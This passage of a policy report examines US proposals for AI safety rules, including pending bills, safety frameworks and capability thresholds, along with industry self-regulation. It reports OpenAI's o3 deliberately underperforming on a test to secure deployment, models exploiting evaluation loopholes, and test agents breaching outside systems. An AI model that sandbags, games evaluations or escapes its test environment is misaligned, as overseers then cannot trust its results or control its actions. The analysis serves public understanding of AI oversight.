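# Should government set safety and capability rules for AI, or leave development to private companies?

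## Who sets the rules for AI in the United States today

The United States has no general law on the safety of artificial intelligence. The handful of companies that build the most capable systems mostly decide for themselves how to test them, what capabilities to allow, and when to release them to the public. These companies are subject to the same ordinary laws as any other. California, New York and Illinois have added their own statutes, and the White House has a set of mostly voluntary arrangements with the leading firms. Several detailed bills before Congress would move some of the decisions to the federal government.

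The debate is mainly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some proposed rules cover safety procedures. For example, a law might require a developer to write and follow a safety framework, which sets out how it will find, judge and reduce a model's severe risks. Other proposals are capability guidelines, which are rules or recommendations about what a system should, may or must not be able to do. Most of the proposals are motivated by catastrophic risk, the risk that a single incident will cause mass casualties or very large damage.

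### How a frontier model comes about

The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, code and images, adjusting the numbers in its network, called weights, a little at a time until the model predicts the material well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, while 20,000 of them running at full speed would take about two months.

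No one can predict exactly what a training run will produce, so the developer tests the model during training and again afterwards. These tests check whether the model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, or break into a computer network on its own. Many developers tie the results to capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Before the public release, the company's staff usually use the model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor, a stage called internal deployment. The company then releases the model by either giving customers access through its servers or publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy and no one can withdraw them.

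Today the developer judges whether it is safe enough to proceed at each stage: whether to start the training run and how to guard the weights from thieves, whether the test results call for a halt, whether staff may use the model, whether to release it, and whether a later modification means repeating the process. Government evaluators see some models early, but only because the developers have agreed to it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

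The best-known AI incident of 2026 happened before release, the stage on which public discussion tends to focus. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test of hacking ability and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days later two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would apply to the breach that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act treats development, internal use and deployment separately, and its emergency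 orders could apply to any of them.

### From private choice to government approval

The most hands-off approach is for government to make no special rules for AI and leave any harm to general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence. Self-regulation is slightly less hands-off. Companies set and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is mostly self-regulation. It is voluntary and relies on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

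Required disclosure is the lightest kind of binding rule. A developer must publish its safety framework, and usually report serious incidents, but still decides most of what the framework contains. A required audit adds an outsider who checks whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would judge whether the very largest developers' safety measures are adequate. These organizations would be private bodies licensed by government. Co-regulation is the term for arrangements in which private bodies write or check the rules and government supervises them.

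Under required testing, officials examine the model itself. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

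Licensing reverses that default, because a company can't release a model until the government approves it. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create such a system for advanced models. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington would go further and license the companies too. Her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require every AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, subject to renewal every ten years. Jayapal has published the plan as a framework but has not introduced it as a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has gone beyond licensing and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

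Hardly anyone in the debate wants either government or private companies to make every decision about AI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in its own freedom, yet it spent part of September lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Trump has encouraged "self-policing", but the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Even Jayapal would leave the engineering to private firms. To assess a call for or against "regulation", readers therefore need to know which decisions would move, and to whom.

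### Federal policy since 2023

In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated government licensing of powerful AI models, according to CSIS. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

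The new administration wanted fewer AI rules, especially from states. Its allies in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. The administration's AI Action Plan, released later that month, called for an end to "red tape and onerous regulation", though it also asked for government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. In December, Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. On March 20, 2026, the White House gave Congress legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The standard would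 preempt state law, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same matter.

Then, in April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The administration's tone changed quickly, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process by which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. It set up a voluntary process for giving the government access to models before release and, as MeriTalk reports, explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the government used existing export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

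There is some dispute about how voluntary the present system is. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That is a journalist's interpretation, and it is hard to reconcile with the text of the June order, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

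Almost everything in this history is executive action. A later president could revoke Trump's orders as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. Executive orders also can't do some things a statute can, such as create a new regulator with its own powers and penalties.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that has come closest to being that statute grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft also covered research funding, cybersecurity, classrooms and job training. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*).

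The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require large developers to have safety frameworks and annual audits. The very largest would also need continuous outside verification.

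The bill also became stricter in the seven weeks between its June draft and its July version. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, read the June draft as relying entirely on private audits after training and giving no federal agency a veto over release. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

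Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a recombined package in December. Broadband Breakfast's November 26 summary of the bill's status mentions no hearing, which suggests that none took place. The bill's July text barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico had reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

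This change upset the bill's bipartisan balance, at least for now. The July version would have required developers to undergo federal audits and, in return, shielded them from further state rules on the same subjects. The new version keeps the audits but removes much of that protection, which may be why Obernolte has not signed on. Trahan says that the two are still talking. The full text had not appeared by November 29, and if H.R. 9925 does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again with a new bill.

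### What the new Congress can do

They would be starting again in a very different Congress. By Lau and colleagues' count, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats still cannot pass laws alone, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which leaves Democrats about thirty votes short in the House and eleven short in the Senate.

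Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. But the poll question combines two subjects, and a voter who is angry about an electricity bill does not necessarily support licensing frontier models. A September poll by AP and the research center NORC is better evidence of whether voters want AI safety rules. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

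Democrats have many proposals but, as AP reported on December 4, no clear consensus on which should go into a final law. Hashim and colleagues consider three bills the leading ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it run a system of evaluations, and give the government some power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act includes a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to government standards, and allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, including Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

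Democrats have not decided who will write AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has declined to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House leadership in January, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

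Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March recommendations. AP summarizes these as protecting children, restraining electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. None of these recommendations covers the testing or release of frontier models, so a deal based on them could pass without changing who makes those decisions. The SAFE AI Act is stronger, but most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment, or July 2028 even if Trump signed it in January.

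## What a safety framework and a capability guideline would each require

In AI safety law, a process rule requires a developer to have a procedure and follow it. A risk standard requires the developer to keep the risk from its model within some limit. A capability rule requires the model to be able, or unable, to do a particular thing. Most bills before Congress mix these.

Three kinds of rule could address the fear that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A process rule would require the developer to test for that ability, write down how it will respond to the results, and then do what it wrote. A risk standard would require it to show that the chance of the model contributing to an attack is low enough, though "low enough" would have to be defined. A capability rule would require that the model be unable to give a novice real help. A developer can follow the process rule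 fully and still release a dangerous model if its procedure is poor. It can also break the capability rule without creating much risk, for instance by keeping the model on an isolated computer that only two people may use.

### Process rules

The best-known American safety framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023. An organization that follows it assigns responsibility for risk ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt ("map"), tests the system ("measure"), and decides which problems to deal with first ("manage"). NIST deliberately set no level of acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

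Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a large developer's main duty would be similar but binding. The developer would have to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework would explain how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, tests each model against them, decides whether to deploy the model or use it internally, brings in a third party to check, protects the weights from theft, and responds to safety incidents. The list is thorough, but each developer would set its own thresholds. One company could set its threshold at any help to a novice, while another set it at guiding a trained virologist through the whole job, and both would comply.

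How much of this freedom survived would depend on the new Under Secretary for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and would then review them every year. A strict Under Secretary could probably use the regulations to narrow the choice of thresholds, while a lenient one could require little more than a paragraph on each topic.

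Process rules are attractive because a regulator can enforce them without knowing how to make a model safe, which nobody fully knows. An auditor can check compliance from the company's records, but records are easy to produce. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which documents merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. Making companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, since each promise is another they could break. Minimum requirements would limit this, but whoever writes them must decide how much risk is acceptable.

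### Risk standards

Regulators of older technologies have expressed that view in numbers. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, each type of failure that would bring down the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Under a safety goal the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of prompt death from other accidents. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. It uses the nuclear figures to guide its decisions, and a plant doesn't break the law just by exceeding them.

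Engineers check for a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours by measuring how often a plane's parts fail and combining the results, rather than by flying the plane that long. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion. This works because the parts' failure rates are known from past use, and because engineers design the two systems so that one cause is unlikely to disable both. A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates. Running a second copy of the model to check the first helps much less than a second hydraulic system does, because the copies share flaws. Some of the danger also comes from people who search for flaws the developer overlooked.

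Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The standard sets no numerical threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $20 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. A model with benefits of only $5 billion would fail even at 1%. The standard therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, whereas an airline can't justify a higher crash risk by showing that a route is popular.

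The bill's approach has a respectable precedent. The Food and Drug Administration weighs benefits against risks when it decides whether to approve a drug, which is why it accepts harsher side effects from a cancer treatment than from a painkiller. But drug companies measure both in trials, and the patient who runs the risk also stands to gain, whereas people who die in an AI catastrophe may never have used the model.

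A regulator with a fixed limit only has to estimate the probability of a defined kind of accident. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also have to estimate the likely size of the disaster and the model's benefits. It would then have to decide what dollar value to put on a death, what period to count over, and whether to credit a model with benefits that a safer competitor would have delivered anyway. The bill's definition does not settle any of these questions.

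The bill is more precise about which disasters count. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The bill doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it excludes the risk from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere. The last exclusion is sensible, but it requires someone to estimate how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn, which is much harder than checking whether the model answers the question.

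That job would fall to the independent verification organizations, and only for the very largest developers. An organization applying for a license would submit its metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate to ensure that models meet the standard. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete. Congress would thus leave the hardest question to private organizations, subject to the Under Secretary's review.

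The benefit test seems easier to pass than a fixed limit but harder to apply, because a developer can project enormous benefits that nobody can disprove before release. The test also requires no further precautions, even inexpensive ones, once the benefits outweigh the risks. British safety law, by contrast, generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

British industry also developed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator argues that it has met it, updating the argument from the first design until the system is retired. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions have lost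 most of what made the originals useful. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests have not revealed any dangerous behavior. An aircraft maker argues mainly from its design decisions, and tests, such as firing birds at the engines, are only part of the evidence. The criticism is fair, but AI developers can't fix the problem just by copying aerospace paperwork, because nobody can yet trace most of a model's behavior to particular decisions in its training the way engineers can explain why a wing holds.

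### Thresholds and required properties

Capability rules can avoid some of these estimates by depending only on what a model can do. The mildest kind is the capability threshold, which triggers safeguards or a halt but forbids nothing by itself.

In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report this in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce. A rule that applied only after danger was proven would not have required these safeguards. When Congress drafts a threshold, it therefore has to decide whether developers must act only once tests show a dangerous ability, or as soon as tests cannot rule one out. That choice could matter as much as the level at which the threshold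 is set. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on November 30 that the law should require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, Common Dreams reported.

Other capability rules require a model to have some property. The clearest example is the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to keep systems capable of being shut down. An inspector can test this with a drill, but a drill mostly shows that a cooperative model can be shut down. The ability to shut a model down also depends on the whole operation around it, including the servers, access keys and night staff. No one can recall published weights, so a strict shutdown rule would amount to a ban on publishing them.

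The federal government already sets some rules for how AI models behave through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. The order reaches companies only through their contracts, so a company that doesn't want federal business can ignore it. Companies that sell to the government, however, may find it simpler to adjust one model for all their users than to keep a separate federal version.

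Neutrality has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the order shows a problem that can arise whenever government requires a model to have a particular property. There is no agreed test for whether a model is neutral. The order therefore lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents, such as evaluation results and the standing instructions they give the model, which makes this capability rule at least partly a process rule.

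### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go furthest. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Both versions have gone to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A Republican Congress was never likely to pass the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance.

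Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI, defined by computing power, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. After the pause, they would need the department's approval for each deployment. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

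The scope of a superintelligence ban depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors have already changed their definition. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they later unveiled, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system about as good as a competent professional at a wide range of tasks would have been illegal under the first wording and might be legal under the second. Neither wording makes clear whether to compare a system with ordinary adults or with the best specialist in each field. There is also no obvious way to average over uneven abilities. Bengio and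 colleagues found in February 2026 that systems capable of gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

The bill's other, broader prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

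Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, mainly objects that the bill would outlaw current frontier models as soon as it took effect. The sponsors would find this hard to rebut, because they said when they announced the bill that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The deception trait may cover even more models, since a chatbot that can bluff in a card game arguably has the capacity to deceive humans.

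Casar has insisted that the bill would not pause all AI, and its supporters could reply that it is meant to stop current frontier AI. The main difficulty is that a ban applying only when a system surpasses people at most things may come too late, because such a system might already be hard to control. To apply before then, the law has to forbid abilities that appear earlier, and useful products already have some of those.

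Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he opposed the ban the day it was announced in September. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called it naive about the complexities of benchmarking and recommended wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead. Under Aguirre's version, developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating to an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient control over them. This would replace the ban with a risk standard and put the burden of proof on the developer. The authority would then have to decide how much control is sufficient instead of what superintelligence is.

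Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a private member's bill in the British Parliament that instead defines superintelligence by a system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, to the point of seriously damaging national security. This definition is closer to what people fear than a comparison with human cognition is. But no one can safely test for that capability, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

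### A model that finds software flaws

These rules can treat the same model very differently, as with Anthropic's Mythos, whose release the company restricted in April. Finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Under a pure process rule, Anthropic would comply by following its own procedure, whether that led to a restricted or a public release. A threshold would trigger safeguards, such as giving the model first to organizations that maintain important software. The Sanders and Casar bill would probably treat the model's hacking ability as a precursor, and defenders would lose it along with criminals.

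Under the FRONTIER Act's risk standard, the answer would depend on the release plan. If defenders get the model some months before attackers do, they can repair many of the flaws it finds, and the benefits may well outweigh the risk. If everyone gets it at once, attackers may exploit the flaws before defenders can write, test and install repairs. The answer would also depend on whether a rival has already released an equally capable model, because withholding this one would then protect fewer people and defenders would need it more. A risk standard therefore fits this case best in principle, but only if the regulator can keep revising its estimate as the market changes. A threshold that leads to staged access requires less information and achieves most of the same result.

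### A model that hides what it can do

Researchers say a model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a document suggesting that a model would not be deployed if it scored too high on a chemistry test. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some of the answers wrong, and it did. The researchers had built the situation to see whether this would happen, so the result shows that sandbagging is possible but not how often it happens elsewhere.

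If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests, its developer can run the required test, get a score below the threshold, and release the model in full compliance with a process rule. Under a capability rule, the developer would be breaking the law without knowing it. If the penalty depends on recklessness, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, a court would have to decide how seriously the developer should have taken the possibility that its tests were wrong.

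A risk standard can at least account for doubt about test results. Suppose that before testing, experts see a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the test always finds the ability unless the model hides it. If a model with the ability would hide it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only from 20% to about 11%. The weak point is the assumption about hiding, because nobody has a good way to estimate how often a model would do it.

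The FRONTIER Act would count it as a critical safety incident if a model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring and this materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception. If a model were caught deliberately underperforming on a bioweapons test, that might therefore count as an incident.

### Can anyone measure capability well enough for the law?

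Testing before release has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A model's ability is also less fixed than a legal threshold implies. Developers now get much of their improvement from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A tester with a small budget may fail to get a model to do something that a customer with a large budget gets it to do a month later.

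Some tests are themselves dangerous, and the Hugging Face breach began during one. Afterwards, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking evaluations and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organizations. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's account suggests that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A law that required more testing of this kind would also need rules for doing it safely.

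Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conclude that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They expect companies to keep operating dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams.

A test can show that a model has an ability much more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks one. For example, a model that breaks into a well-defended network during a supervised test has shown that it has that ability. Such results are strong enough to trigger a legal duty to add safeguards or restrict access. The same tests are probably too weak to certify that a model is safe, and they are even less able to support a numerical limit like those in aviation.

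The SAFE AI Act's limit on how fast models gain in capability would require even better measurement, since officials would need a scale for comparing one model's improvement with another's. The closest measure so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reported. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which leaves out a lot of important work. If the law limited progress on one set of tasks, developers would have good reason to improve their models at other tasks instead.

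## Self-regulation by AI companies and how well promises have been kept

While Congress decides which of these rules to adopt, if any, frontier developers work under rules they set themselves. A company can write its own safety framework, join other companies in a public promise, help set up an industry body to write standards, or join a self-regulatory organization that works under a government agency. Since 2023, AI companies have produced at least a dozen frameworks and several rounds of joint promises. Their main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, shares research and good practice but does not judge anyone's models. Plans for a body with more authority were still unfinished in early December 2026.

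### From test to release decision

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how, under most safety frameworks, the developer commits in advance to a set of tests, thresholds and safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fairly typical example. The company tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

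The company then tests the model. Testers have to try hard to draw out the ability, because a real attacker would, and a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks for the French nonprofit SaferAI. They gave OpenAI 90% for its plans to do this kind of testing, one of the highest marks in the study.

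If the model reaches High, or the tests can't rule it out, OpenAI prepares safeguards. It trains the model to resist jailbreaks, prompts that get around its restrictions. It also monitors how people use the model and may limit some abilities to vetted users. These safeguards must be ready before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until they are ready. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution.

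The sequence is sensible, but the company makes every judgment in it. No framework in the SaferAI study set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. The companies also set different thresholds for the harm they are trying to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

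Both OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. Such a clause makes sense for one company alone, but if every company has one, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

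### What holds a company to its word

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Companies' reasons for keeping their promises were mostly commercial before then, and still are in most of the country.

Customers can leave, and a company with a reputation for dangerous products will struggle to win new ones. This pressure works best when the customer bears the harm. A bank that buys a coding agent cares a great deal whether the agent might delete its records, but has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to design a virus. Economists call the second kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people other than those who chose the activity. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that AI companies already have strong natural incentives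 to move at a safe pace. This is probably true where customers bear the harm, as with the bank's records.

Investors have similarly mixed motives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would delay the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Shareholders would lose a great deal of money in a disaster, but no more than they invested, while people outside the company could die.

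Employees are probably a stronger check than investors, because they are hard to replace and know what happens inside the company. When Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. But employees can only apply this pressure if they are free to speak, and until that month, departing staff could lose their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Managers can also ignore employees' warnings. Basu cites a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

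The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The commission usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

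A safety framework is harder for the FTC to enforce. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so leaving the system running would not clearly break the promise. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot for its policy on biological weapons. It would have a better case against a company that advertised an outside safety audit it never had.

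### Promises made together

Competition gives each company a reason to cut corners before its rivals do, and joint promises are supposed to weaken that reason. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company test models for weaknesses before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do.

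Sixteen companies from several countries went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made their own pledge in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before making them public, according to Zhang and colleagues.

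The most recent American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which both train large models and have published frameworks, did not sign.

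The Accord's text fits on one page and calls for four layers of control:

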